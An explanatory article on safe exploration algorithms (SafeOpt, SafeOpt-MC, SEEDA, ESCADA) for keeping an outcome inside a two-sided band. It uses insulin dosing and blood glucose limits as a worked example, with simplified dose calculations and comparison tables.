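# Safe learning when a variable must stay between a lower and an upper limit

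## Blood glucose and the learning problem it poses

In machine learning, safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error when some trials could do harm. An algorithm that adjusts a machine or a treatment has to try settings whose effects it does not yet know, and a safe one tries only settings that it has good grounds to think harmless. Most such methods guard one limit, such as a floor below which performance must not fall. Some variables, though, do harm when they are either too low or too high. The range between the lower and upper limits is a band, and the requirement that every outcome stay inside it is a two-sided constraint. *ESCADA* (Demirel, Celik and Tekin, 2021) gave the name leveling to the task of keeping an outcome close to a target inside such a band, whereas the more usual task is to make an outcome as large as possible.

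Most of the examples come from medicine. Blood sodium should stay between 135 and 145 milliequivalents per liter (mEq/L). Intensive-care patients often drift above or below that range, and doctors have no agreed way to fit the electrolyte dose to each patient. Blood pressure can also be too low or too high, and patients differ in how strongly they respond to the same drug. But researchers have mostly tested leveling algorithms on blood glucose.

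### Two limits, and a drug that works in one direction

Blood carries the sugar glucose to the body's cells, and the hormone insulin moves it into most of them. In type 1 diabetes the pancreas has lost the cells that make insulin, so patients must take insulin themselves, both as a slow background supply and as an extra dose, called a bolus, before meals. The usual band for blood glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dl). Levels below this band are called hypoglycemia, and those above it hyperglycemia.

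Low glucose can cause harm within minutes. In people without diabetes, the body starts to react to falling glucose at about 70 mg/dl, according to the American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024), a chapter of its guidelines for clinicians. The signs include shakiness, sweating and confusion. Below 54 mg/dl, the brain begins to run short of fuel and the patient needs immediate treatment. A severe episode can end in seizure, coma or death, and a milder one can still cause a fall or a car crash. Some people who have had diabetes for a long time stop feeling the warning signs, so nobody can rely on the patient to notice that glucose is near the lower limit.

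High glucose mostly does its damage over years. Cells in the nerves, the retina and the kidneys take up glucose without needing insulin, so when the blood holds too much of it, they do too. A large trial in type 1 diabetes, the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, compared intensive with standard treatment. The measure was A1C, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months, and it came to about 7% in the intensive group and 9% in the other. Rates of eye, kidney and nerve complications were 50 to 76% lower in the intensive group. (A severe lack of insulin can also cause an emergency within hours or days, so the upper limit is not only a long-term matter.)

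Despite those figures, the ACCORD trial suggests that pushing glucose as low as possible can be dangerous. The trial studied older patients with type 2 diabetes, and its organizers stopped the intensive treatment after a median of 3.5 years because more patients were dying on it. The American Diabetes Association lists frequent hypoglycemia, large early insulin doses and weight gain among the serious concerns about that treatment, but says the relation between low glucose and the deaths was not straightforward.

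The lower limit is especially awkward for a learning algorithm because insulin only lowers glucose, and an injected dose keeps working for hours and can't be taken back. An algorithm that can only choose insulin doses can make up for too small a dose by giving more later. Demirel and colleagues cite a figure of 9% for the share of daily insulin that comes from such correction doses. But the algorithm can't correct too large a dose, because the patient then has to eat something sugary or get an injection of glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

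### The bolus calculator

Many patients choose their mealtime dose with a short formula, the bolus calculator:

dose = carbohydrate / ICR + (current glucose − target) / CF

The insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio (ICR) is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit (U) of insulin covers. The correction factor (CF) is the number of mg/dl by which one unit lowers glucose. The first term covers the meal, and the second corrects the patient's starting glucose level. If the sum is negative, the dose is zero.

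Take a patient who is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate, with an ICR of 15 g/U, a CF of 30 mg/dl per unit, a current glucose of 142.5 mg/dl and a target of 112.5. The meal calls for 60/15 = 4 U and the correction for 30/30 = 1 U, so the dose is 5 U. The same two numbers also give a rough model of what any other dose would do. One gram of carbohydrate raises glucose by CF/ICR = 2 mg/dl, so the meal adds 120 mg/dl, and each unit of insulin takes away 30:

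glucose after the meal = 142.5 + 120 − 30 × dose = 262.5 − 30 × dose

At 5 U this gives exactly 112.5. Glucose stays at or below 180 if the dose is at least 2.75 U, and at or above 70 if the dose is at most 6.42 U. The target is closer to the lower limit, so the patient can take 2.25 U too little but only 1.42 U too much.

All of this depends on the ICR being correct, but the ICR is an estimate. Suppose the calculator still uses 15 while the patient's true value is different.

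| True ICR (g/U) | Glucose after the meal | Result of 5 U | Safe doses | Dose that reaches the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 322.5 − 30 × dose | 172.5 mg/dl | 4.75 to 8.42 U | 7 U |
| 15 | 262.5 − 30 × dose | 112.5 mg/dl | 2.75 to 6.42 U | 5 U |
| 20 | 232.5 − 30 × dose | 82.5 mg/dl | 1.75 to 5.42 U | 4 U |

The 5 U dose keeps all three patients inside the band, though two of them only narrowly. It would keep a patient inside the band for any true ICR between about 9.6 and 23.2. At an ICR of 8, it leaves the patient at 217.5 mg/dl, which is above the band.

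The last column shows why an algorithm has to learn. The first patient would do best on 7 U, but that dose would take the second down to 52.5 mg/dl and the third to 22.5. Only doses between 4.75 and 5.42 U are safe for all three. To go beyond that range, an algorithm has to determine which patient it is treating, and it can only do so by giving doses. Getting the ICR and CF right for each patient is difficult in practice, as Demirel and colleagues point out, and even a well-tuned formula leaves out other characteristics that affect the response.

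### The leveling problem stated formally

The setting is a contextual bandit, a standard model of learning in which an algorithm repeatedly sees a situation, picks one action and observes the outcome of that action only. It never learns what another action would have done. For insulin, each round n is a meal:

1. The learner sees the context zₙ, here the carbohydrate in the meal and the glucose level before it.
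2. It picks a dose dₙ between zero and some maximum.
3. It observes yₙ = f(zₙ, dₙ) + noise, where f is the patient's true response, which the learner does not know, and the noise averages out to zero.

With T for the target and Tmin and Tmax for the two limits, the task over N rounds is to

minimize R = |f(z₁, d₁) − T| + … + |f(z_N, d_N) − T|

subject to Tmin ≤ f(zₙ, dₙ) ≤ Tmax in every round n.

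Demirel and colleagues also require that the target lie strictly inside the band and that some dose can reach it in every context. *Safe Linear Leveling Bandits* (Demirel, Ozdemir and Tekin, 2021) poses the same problem for the simpler case in which the outcome is a linear function of context and action.

The sum R is the regret, which in bandit theory is the total gap between the outcomes a learner obtained and the best ones it could have obtained. Here the best outcome is the target, so the gap in each round is the distance from the target. If the patient with the true ICR of 10 takes 5 U at every such meal, each meal adds 60 mg/dl to the regret, and after 15 meals the total is 900. A learner whose doses approach 7 U adds less and less regret per meal. Theorists look for proofs that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because the average distance from the target then shrinks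 towards zero.

Regret does not depend on the limits. In the running example, a dose of 3 U leads to 172.5 mg/dl and a dose of 7 U to 52.5 mg/dl. Both are 60 mg/dl from the target and so have the same regret, but the first is inside the band and the second requires immediate treatment. The limits therefore have to be a separate condition that holds in every round, not just on average, including the early rounds when the learner knows least.

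The constraint applies to f, the response without noise. If the noise is only error in the glucose meter, f is the patient's actual glucose, which is the right quantity to constrain. But if some of the noise is real variation in the body from one day to the next, actual glucose can leave the band in a round that counts as safe.

### What the learner has to go on

Without assumptions about f, a learner could never conclude that an untried dose is safe, because the response could take any value, even at a dose between two it has tried. The algorithms for leveling use a few statistical tools to constrain the response at untried doses.

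A Gaussian process is a model of an unknown function that gives, for every input, a predicted value and a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. Its main ingredient is the kernel, a function k(x, x′) that expresses how closely the outcomes at two inputs go together. Neighboring doses usually get a high value and distant doses a low one. Once the learner has tried some inputs and collected their outcomes in a list y, the model's prediction and variance at a new input x are

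prediction: μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

variance: σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of tried inputs, k(x) those between x and each tried input, s² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. The first line is a weighted combination of past outcomes. The second starts from the uncertainty before any trial and subtracts what the trials have revealed.

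In an invented example, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 40 mg/dl at every dose before any trial, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 mg/dl. A single trial of 5 U reduces the standard deviation at that dose to 9.7 mg/dl. It falls to 19.5 mg/dl at a nearby dose whose outcome has a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome at 5 U, and to 35 mg/dl at a more distant dose with a correlation of 0.5. Since the context is part of the input, a trial at one meal also reduces the uncertainty about similar meals.

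The confidence interval is the range that, according to the model, contains the true outcome with a stated high probability. It extends some multiple of the standard deviation above and below the prediction. With a multiple of 2 and a prediction of 112.5 mg/dl, the interval at 5 U would run from about 93 to 132 mg/dl. A safety proof needs the intervals to contain the true outcomes for all doses in all rounds at once, which requires a larger multiple than a single prediction does.

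The Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on how fast the outcome can change as the action changes. In the running example, glucose falls by 30 mg/dl per unit, so any bound of 30 or more is correct. If the learner assumes a bound of 40 and has observed that 5 U gives 112.5, then 6 U must give between 72.5 and 152.5. That range is inside the band, so the learner can classify 6 U as safe without trying it. For 7 U the range is 32.5 to 192.5, which extends outside the band, so the bound can't establish whether that dose is safe. Assuming a larger constant makes the learner more cautious, but assuming one below 30 can lead it to classify a dangerous dose as safe.

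The learner has no data when it chooses the first dose, so it starts from an initial safe set, the actions that the algorithm's designers assume to be safe before learning starts. Demirel and colleagues take theirs from the bolus calculator. In the running example, the initial safe set could contain only 5 U, which would be safe for the three patients in the table but not for the one with an ICR of 8. The algorithm then adds doses to its safe set, the actions it has certified so far, and uses an acquisition rule to pick the next action from that set.

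### How to measure violations

The simplest measure is event frequency, which is the share of doses after which glucose is below 70 mg/dl and the share after which it is above 180. It corresponds closely to the formal constraint, but it gives 69 mg/dl the same weight as 40. It also depends on when glucose is measured. Demirel and colleagues take one reading 150 minutes after the meal, and a patient who is inside the band then may have been outside it an hour before.

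Patients who wear a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor under the skin that takes readings day and night, can use time in range instead, the share of time that glucose spends inside the band. The American Diabetes Association sets these goals:

| Glucose (mg/dl) | Most adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 180 | more than 70% of the time | more than 50% |
| Below 70 | less than 4% | less than 1% |
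| Below 54 | less than 1% | less than 1% |
| Above 180 | less than 25% | less than 50% |
| Above 250 | less than 5% | less than 10% |

The 2026 edition of the guidelines, which *Paradigm Shifts in Diabetes Management* (2026) reviews, leaves the general goals for time in range and time below range unchanged. It updates the figure for adapting those goals to a patient's age, frailty and health, as Diabetes & Primary Care's *The 2026 ADA Standards of Care* (2025) notes.

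For most adults, the goals allow nearly six hours a day above the band but less than one hour below it. For older adults, they allow up to 12 hours above and about 15 minutes below. Clinicians accept more high glucose, despite its harm, to avoid low glucose. The formal problem treats the two limits alike and allows no time outside either, so a treatment could meet every clinical goal in the table and still break the constraint every day.

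A risk function grades the readings by how dangerous they are. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use one that goes back to work by Boris Kovatchev and colleagues in the 1990s:

risk = 10 × f(G)², with f(G) = 1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)

Here G is glucose in mg/dl, ln is the natural logarithm, and f is unrelated to the response function above. The logarithm stretches the low end of the scale and compresses the high end. The constants make f zero at about 112.5 mg/dl, the target in the running example.

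| Glucose (mg/dl) | 50 | 70 | 112.5 | 180 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 22.5 | 7.8 | 0 | 7.7 | 11.6 | 22.4 |

The risk is almost the same at the lower limit of 70 mg/dl as at the upper limit of 180 mg/dl, although 70 is much closer to the target. Beyond the limits, the risk rises faster on the low side. It roughly triples when glucose falls 20 mg/dl below the lower limit, but increases by half when glucose rises 20 mg/dl above the upper one. Glucose has to reach about 250 mg/dl before the risk equals that at 50 mg/dl. The two doses with equal regret also differ in risk, which is 6.4 at 172.5 mg/dl and 19.9 at 52.5 mg/dl.

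Researchers often report the low and high sides separately. The low blood glucose index is the average risk over all readings when every reading above the zero point counts as 0, and the high blood glucose index is the same average when every reading below the zero point counts as 0. For the pair of readings above, the low index is about 10 and the high index about 3. Because both indices are averages, they can stay low despite a rare dangerous reading. One reading of 40 mg/dl among 99 at the target gives a low index of only 0.36, so an index is best read alongside the event frequency.

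### The simulator

Testing an unproven dosing algorithm on patients would be dangerous and hard to defend ethically, so nearly all of the experiments use virtual patients. The most common source is the UVA/Padova simulator, from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova, which has US Food and Drug Administration approval. Its differential equations describe how a meal enters the blood, how insulin spreads from the injection site, and how the two act on glucose. An experimenter enters a meal and an insulin dose, and the simulator computes the resulting glucose level. The version that Demirel and colleagues use has 30 virtual patients with different physiological parameters: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. Their test meals contain 20 to 80 g of carbohydrate, and the patients' glucose starts between 100 and 150 mg/dl.

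Kwon and colleagues built a broader simulator on the same family of models, adding type 2 diabetes, with and without an insulin pump, and patients who may not follow the algorithm's advice. The algorithm has no access to the parameters that set a patient's insulin sensitivity or how quickly insulin and food take effect, much as it has no access to the true ICR in the running example.

The straight line 262.5 − 30 × dose is far cruder than either simulator, where the glucose response can be nonlinear and unfolds over hours. The simulators are also simplifications. Stress and unannounced meals can make a glucose forecast wrong, and Kwon and colleagues say their safety check may fail in either case.

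## What one-sided safe exploration does and where it fails

Researchers worked out how to learn safely above a lower limit years before anyone wrote an algorithm for leveling. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced the best-known method, SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. SafeOpt is a Bayesian optimization method. Such methods look for the best setting of an unknown system in as few trials as possible, usually by modeling the system with a Gaussian process. Many later methods, including those for leveling, reuse SafeOpt's way of certifying that untried actions are safe.

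### How SafeOpt stays above a floor

SafeOpt looks for the action with the highest outcome, and it may only try actions whose outcome is at least h, the floor. The designer supplies an initial safe set, a Gaussian process and a Lipschitz constant L. Each round then has five steps:

1. Compute a confidence interval for the outcome of every action. SafeOpt keeps only the part that lies inside all earlier intervals for that action, so an interval can shrink but never grow. Its ends are the lower bound l(x) and the upper bound u(x).
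2. Expand the safe set. A new action x′ joins if some action x already in the set satisfies l(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. List the possible optima. These are the safe actions whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set.
4. List the possible expanders. These are the safe actions that would bring new ones into the set if their outcome turned out to equal the upper bound.
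5. Try the action with the widest confidence interval on either list, and update the model with the result.

In the running example, suppose the floor is 70 mg/dl, the learner assumes an L of 40 mg/dl per unit, and a trial of 5 U has narrowed the interval at that dose to between 102.5 and 122.5 mg/dl. The lower bound is 32.5 mg/dl above the floor, so SafeOpt certifies every dose within 32.5/40 = 0.81 U of 5 U, from 4.19 to 5.81 U. The 5 U dose is also a possible expander, because an outcome of 122.5 mg/dl would extend the safe set to 1.31 U on either side.

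A simpler variant of SafeOpt certifies an action as safe when the lower bound of that action's own confidence interval is above the lower limit. This variant needs no Lipschitz constant and relies entirely on the Gaussian process.

The list includes possible expanders because an algorithm that tries only promising actions can get stuck. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a rule that always tries the certified action with the highest upper bound. On 100 randomly generated functions, that rule ended up further from the optimum on average than SafeOpt did. It sometimes skipped poor actions near the floor that, if tried, would have allowed it to certify better ones.

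SafeOpt guarantees, with a probability the user chooses in advance, both that no trial falls below the floor and that after a finite number of rounds it can identify an action whose outcome is within a small tolerance ε of the best reachable one. An action is reachable if a learner could certify it as safe step by step from the initial safe set. If an unsafe gap separates that set from the true optimum, SafeOpt does not cross the gap. The bound on the number of rounds grows with the number of reachable actions and with 1/ε², so halving ε at least quadruples the bound.

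Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on two sets of real data. One recorded how strongly the leg muscles of rats with spinal cord injuries responded to 351 electrical stimulations, with 126 different electrode settings. The other contained 943 people's ratings of 1,682 films. They compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, a standard algorithm that tries the action with the highest upper confidence bound and has no safety check. GP-UCB soon chose stimulations that produced weak responses and films that people disliked, while SafeOpt rarely did. In both tasks a higher outcome was always better, so only a lower limit was needed.

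### StageOpt and GoOSE

SafeOpt alternates between expanding the safe set and looking for the optimum. StageOpt, which Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) present in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, does one after the other. In the first stage it tries only possible expanders, choosing the one with the widest interval each time, and in the second it runs an ordinary optimizer, such as GP-UCB, inside the set it has certified. This suits treatments whose safety and benefit require different measurements, since a clinician can spend the first stage checking only whether a stimulation is comfortable. When Sui, Zhuang and colleagues tested StageOpt on patients with spinal cord injuries, it explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found better settings.

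A separate expansion stage is much less attractive for insulin. Possible expanders tend to lie at the edge of the safe set, so a patient would spend many meals on doses chosen because they might leave glucose close to a limit. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) criticizes SafeOpt and StageOpt more generally for exploring the whole safe set, including parts irrelevant to the optimum. In one of the paper's illustrations, StageOpt keeps testing actions near the floor even though the best action is already known to be safe.

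GoOSE is an add-on that makes an existing unsafe algorithm safe. The existing algorithm suggests an action, and if GoOSE has already certified it as safe, the trial goes ahead. Otherwise, GoOSE tries certified actions that are informative about the suggested one until it can either certify the suggestion or rule it out, in which case the algorithm suggests another. GoOSE thus expands the safe set only where doing so helps reach the goal, and in the experiments it needed far fewer trials than the earlier methods.

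Suppose the safe set runs from 4.19 to 5.81 U and the unsafe algorithm suggests 3.5 U. GoOSE might first try 4.25 U, use the resulting glucose of about 135 mg/dl to establish that 3.5 U would also keep glucose above the floor, and only then allow 3.5 U. On a machine that resets between trials, the extra test takes only a little time. But a patient takes one dose for a meal, and by the time the result of 4.25 U is known, the insulin is in the body and the meal is over. Demirel and colleagues rule out GoOSE because treatment does not allow several doses for one decision.

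If one put off the suggested dose and ran GoOSE's test at the next meal, the test would be a real treatment, with its own effect on the patient and its own distance from the target. The next meal would probably also differ in carbohydrate content and starting glucose, so the question the test was meant to answer would have changed.

### A medical method with only a cap

Drug trials have their own form of one-sided safety. In an early cancer trial, doctors want a dose that works, and they want to limit the share of patients whom the drug seriously harms. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020) designed the SEEDA algorithm for this setting in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*. Each patient receives one of a fixed number of doses, and the doctors record whether it worked and whether it was toxic. With θ for the highest acceptable toxicity rate and δ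 for the acceptable chance of failure, the task over n patients is to

maximize the expected number of patients for whom the drug works

subject to: the average toxicity is at most θ, with probability at least 1 − δ.

SEEDA assumes that toxicity rises with the dose along a curve with one unknown parameter. After each patient, it updates its estimate of that parameter, works out which doses probably keep toxicity below the cap, and picks the one with the highest upper confidence bound on efficacy. Shen and colleagues prove that the expected number of patients who receive an unsafe dose stays below a constant, however large the trial grows.

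SEEDA offers weaker protection than SafeOpt. It begins by giving each dose to one patient, including any doses that are too toxic, and its constraint limits average toxicity over the trial, not toxicity for each patient. It also has no lower limit on efficacy, so a dose too small to work reduces the total efficacy that SEEDA maximizes but never violates the constraint.

SEEDA could be applied to insulin by counting hypoglycemia as toxicity and a glucose outcome of at most 180 mg/dl as efficacy, but it would not meet the two-sided constraint, because glucose after any single meal could still fall above or below the band. It would prevent as much hyperglycemia as it could while holding hypoglycemia to a set rate. This resembles the clinical goals, which tolerate more time above the band than below it. SEEDA also learns one dose for a whole group of patients rather than a dose for each patient.

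### Checking one limit of a band

Suppose a designer applies SafeOpt to glucose with a floor of 70 mg/dl and no ceiling, because low glucose is the more urgent danger. In the running example, glucose after the meal is 262.5 − 30 × dose. Even if the learner knew this line exactly, the floor check would pass every dose from 0 to 6.42 U, including those below 2.75 U, which leave the patient above 180 mg/dl.

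SafeOpt's objective makes the problem worse because it searches for the highest outcome, which here is the highest glucose. The table shows how this could happen if the doses come in steps of 0.25 U, L is 40, and each trial narrows the interval at that dose to 10 mg/dl on either side of the true value. The table includes only the low doses, though SafeOpt would also try some higher ones.

| Dose tried | Glucose after the meal | Lower bound minus floor | Lowest dose SafeOpt then certifies |
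|---|---|---|---|
| 5 U | 112.5 mg/dl | 32.5 mg/dl | 4.25 U |
| 4.25 U | 135 mg/dl | 55 mg/dl | 3 U |
| 3 U | 172.5 mg/dl | 92.5 mg/dl | 0.75 U |
| 0.75 U | 240 mg/dl | 160 mg/dl | 0 U |
| 0 U | 262.5 mg/dl | | |

The fourth trial takes the patient far above the band, even though every confidence interval is correct and every dose satisfies the constraint the designer wrote. The steps also grow, from 0.75 to 1.25 to 2.25 U, as glucose rises toward the upper limit, which SafeOpt does not check. They grow because a larger margin above the floor lets SafeOpt certify a larger change of dose.

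Enforcing only the ceiling is more dangerous than enforcing only the floor. To do this with SafeOpt, the designer would reverse the sign of glucose, so that the algorithm looks for the lowest glucose and keeps it at or below 180 mg/dl. A dose of 7 U passes the ceiling check even though it leaves the patient at 52.5 mg/dl, and so does every larger dose. Under the same assumptions as in the table, a trial of 5 U would certify doses up to 6.25 U, and a trial of 6.25 U would certify doses up to 8.5 U. According to the line, 8.5 U would lower glucose to 7.5 mg/dl, so the third trial could be fatal.

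Replacing the objective removes this drift, but the patient's glucose can still fall dangerously low. Suppose an algorithm aims at 112.5 mg/dl and checks only the upper limit. If its early estimate of the patient's insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio is 10 when the true value is 15, it will calculate that 7 U brings glucose exactly to the target. That dose passes the upper-limit check, and the patient's glucose again ends up at 52.5 mg/dl.

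Many safety systems handle uncertainty by falling back on an action known to be harmless. In SEEDA's toxicity model, a smaller dose is always safer, so a cautious doctor can reduce the dose. With insulin, neither a smaller nor a larger dose is always safer. Without insulin, the blood glucose of the patient in the running example reaches 262.5 mg/dl. Any meal with more than 18.75 g of carbohydrate takes this patient above the upper limit of 180 mg/dl without insulin, and the test meals of Demirel and colleagues all contain at least 20 g. The safe fallback is an intermediate dose that depends on the patient and the meal.

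### Writing the band as two constraints

The obvious fix is to check both limits. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) had already extended SafeOpt to several constraints. Its algorithm, SafeOpt-MC, maximizes one function while requiring any number of other functions to stay at or above zero. It was developed for robots, where good performance often does not ensure safety. For example, a controller that reacts very strongly may follow its path closely on average and still overshoot dangerously, so a minimum performance requirement does not prevent the overshoot.

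A designer can express the glucose band in this form with two functions:

g₁(dose) = glucose − 70 ≥ 0

g₂(dose) = 180 − glucose ≥ 0

SafeOpt-MC certifies a dose only if it passes the check for every constraint. In the running example, with the same step size, L and interval widths, a trial of 5 U again certifies doses from 4.25 to 5.75 U. After a trial of 4.25 U, the floor check alone would certify doses down to 3 U, but the ceiling check certifies them only down to 3.5 U. A trial of 3.5 U extends the set to 3.25 U. The set stops there because glucose at 3.25 U is 165 mg/dl with an upper bound of 175, and the remaining 5 mg/dl do not cover another step. On the high side, the set stops at 6 U, where glucose is 82.5 mg/dl. The final set of 3.25 to 6 U lies inside the truly safe range of 2.75 to 6.42 U.

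The two constraints express the band correctly, and the guarantee still applies, so no trial breaks either limit if the confidence intervals contain the true values. The failures in the running example come from checking only one limit and from maximizing the outcome, so they don't show that Gaussian processes or SafeOpt's way of certifying actions are unsuitable for a band. StageOpt could also express the band, since its formal problem allows several safety functions, each with its own threshold.

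SafeOpt-MC also works on real hardware. Berkenkamp and colleagues used it to tune the flight controllers of a small four-rotor drone. In one experiment, it started with a poor controller and found a much better one over 30 test flights, without ever trying an unsafe setting. In another, the same search without the safety constraint explored more widely and eventually tried an unsafe setting. In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) adapted the approach to tune the steering of a real test car, which stayed on the track.

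*Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Krishnamoorthy and Doyle, 2022) also applies safe Bayesian optimization to mealtime insulin. It combines the approach with an interior point method, which penalizes solutions more heavily the closer they get to a limit. The algorithm starts with no information about the individual patient.

### What the two constraints leave undone

SafeOpt-MC still maximizes an objective. If that objective is glucose, the two constraints keep glucose below the ceiling, but the algorithm settles on the highest level it can certify as safe, which is 165 mg/dl in the example. If the designer reverses the objective's sign, it settles on the lowest, 82.5 mg/dl. Both values are within the limits, but neither is the target of 112.5 mg/dl.

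The designer therefore has to supply a different function to maximize, such as the negative distance from the target, and distance can be harder to learn than glucose. The same function could also serve as the safety constraint if the target were 125 mg/dl, halfway between the limits, because the band would then be all outcomes within 55 mg/dl of the target. With a target of 112.5 mg/dl, the lower limit is 42.5 mg/dl away and the upper one 67.5, so no single distance fits both.

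Even with a suitable objective, SafeOpt-MC uses some trials to map the safe set. In the running example, the first dose, 5 U, is already right. SafeOpt-MC would still try doses such as 3.5 and 5.75 U because they might expand the set, leaving the patient 45 mg/dl above the target after one meal and 22.5 mg/dl below it after another. Its guarantee concerns the quality of the action it recommends after enough trials. This suits tuning a drone, where the test flights can be discarded, but each trial for a patient is a meal, and the regret includes how far the patient's glucose ends up from the target.

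The encoding is also wasteful, because g₁ and g₂ are derived from the same unknown function. One glucose reading gives the value of both, as well as the objective, which is the distance from the target. SafeOpt-MC nevertheless treats the objective and the two constraints as three functions with three measurements per trial. Its confidence intervals must hold for all three at once, and the formula for their width contains a term that grows with the total number of measurements. Before the fifteenth dose, that total is 42, although the patient has had only 14 readings. Counting each reading three times widens the intervals, so the safe set expands more slowly.

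A designer can model the three functions separately or together. Menn and colleagues give each constraint its own Gaussian process. For a glucose band, two such models would mirror each other if the designer set them up to match. They would not match under the usual convention, which gives every function an average of zero before any data arrive. An average of zero means a glucose of 70 mg/dl for g₁ and 180 mg/dl for g₂, so the two models would predict different glucose levels for the same untried dose.

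Berkenkamp and colleagues also describe a joint model, whose kernel can express how the functions are related, for example that g₂ always falls when g₁ rises. But their proofs don't cover correlated noise, and here the noise in both functions comes from the same reading and differs only in sign. Treating the two values as independent measurements would count every reading twice. In the earlier example of a single trial at 5 U, the standard deviation after the trial would be 7.0 mg/dl instead of the correct 9.7. The confidence interval, on which the safety guarantee depends, would then be too narrow. A designer can avoid this by building the correlation of the noise into the kernel, which Berkenkamp and colleagues mention as an option.

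The work for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, so a joint model of three functions takes about 27 times as long as a model of one. An ordinary laptop can manage either for a few hundred meals, so the extra computation matters less than the needlessly wide intervals and the double counting. Using one model of glucose, and reading both limits off its confidence interval, avoids both of these problems. Demirel and colleagues do this in ESCADA.

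### How ESCADA's designers compare the methods

In an appendix, Demirel and colleagues compare ESCADA with six earlier methods. Three are SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE. The fourth is a safe variant of GP-UCB by Amani and colleagues (2020), which begins with pure exploration, and the fifth is a constrained method by Gelbart and colleagues (2014). The sixth is Predictive Entropy Search with Constraints (PESC), which Hernández-Lobato, Gelbart and colleagues (2015) describe in *A General Framework for Constrained Bayesian Optimization using Information-based Search*.

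| Method | Safe during exploration | Efficient | Two-sided constraint | New acquisition rule with regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Gelbart and colleagues | no | yes | no | no |
| PESC | no | yes | yes | no |
| StageOpt | yes | no | no | no |
| SafeOpt | yes | no | no | no |
| GoOSE | yes | yes | no | no |
| ESCADA | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A method is "efficient" if it makes no trials solely to expand the safe set. The "yes" for GoOSE is generous by this definition, because its test trials are meant to expand the set, although only toward an action that the other algorithm has suggested.

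PESC is the only earlier method listed in the table as handling a two-sided constraint. It picks the trial that should reveal the most about where the best permissible action lies. Nothing in PESC forbids a trial that breaks a limit, and such a trial can reveal a lot about where the limit is. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) treats constrained and safe Bayesian optimization as separate variants and notes that earlier reviews often overlook or conflate such variants. Menn and colleagues explain that a constrained method only has to end with a permissible action, whereas a safe method has to keep to permissible actions throughout. PESC could therefore give a patient 7 U on the way to finding that 5 U is best.

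The column for two-sided constraints understates what earlier methods could do. Demirel and colleagues write in their main text that all earlier works consider a one-sided constraint, which contradicts their own table entry for PESC. They mark StageOpt "no", although a designer can give it a lower and an upper limit as two safety functions. The table omits SafeOpt-MC, which by the same criteria would get a "yes" for safety during exploration and for the two-sided constraint, and a "no" in the other two columns. ESCADA's advantages over SafeOpt-MC are that it aims at a target, has a bound on regret and needs only one model of glucose.

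## Certifying an action against both limits

Before each dose, ESCADA takes the doses it has already certified for the current meal and looks for others to add. A new dose d′ joins the safe set if some certified dose d passes two tests:

l(d) − L × distance(d, d′) ≥ Tmin

u(d) + L × distance(d, d′) ≤ Tmax

Here l(d) and u(d) are the lower and upper ends of the confidence interval at d. The first test is SafeOpt's check against the lower limit, and the second applies the same reasoning to the upper limit. Once a dose is added to the set, it is never removed.

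Each meal has its own safe set. The tests compare two doses for the same meal, so a dose that is safe with 60 g of carbohydrate can't be used to certify a dose for 30 g. ESCADA therefore needs at least one initial safe dose for every meal that may occur.

In the general version of the rule, Demirel and colleagues measure distance with the kernel, as √(k(d, d) − 2k(d, d′) + k(d′, d′)), so two doses are close if the model predicts similar outcomes for them. L is then a bound on the norm of f, which measures how irregular f is relative to the kernel. They note that plain distance in units also works for insulin if L is well above the patient's correction factor, and the running example uses plain distance.

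### Two trials in the running example

Suppose the only initial safe dose is 4 U, which leaves the patient at 142.5 mg/dl. The assumed L is 30 mg/dl per unit, exactly this patient's correction factor. Trying a dose narrows the interval at that dose to 10 mg/dl on either side of the true value.

| Dose tried | Interval (mg/dl) | Margin above 70 | Margin below 180 | Step either way | Doses it certifies |
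|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 U | 132.5 to 152.5 | 62.5 | 27.5 | 0.92 U | 3.08 to 4.92 U |
| 4.92 U | 105 to 125 | 35 | 55 | 1.17 U | 3.75 to 6.08 U |

The step is the smaller margin divided by L. After the first trial, the target dose of 5 U is still just outside the range that can be certified. The second trial extends the range to include 5 U, because its interval lies closer to the middle of the band and so its smaller margin is larger.

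The safe set now runs from 3.08 to 6.08 U and can't grow while the intervals stay this wide. At 3.08 U glucose is 170 mg/dl, so the interval reaches the upper limit, and at 6.08 U it reaches the lower limit. The truly safe range is wider, from 2.75 to 6.42 U.

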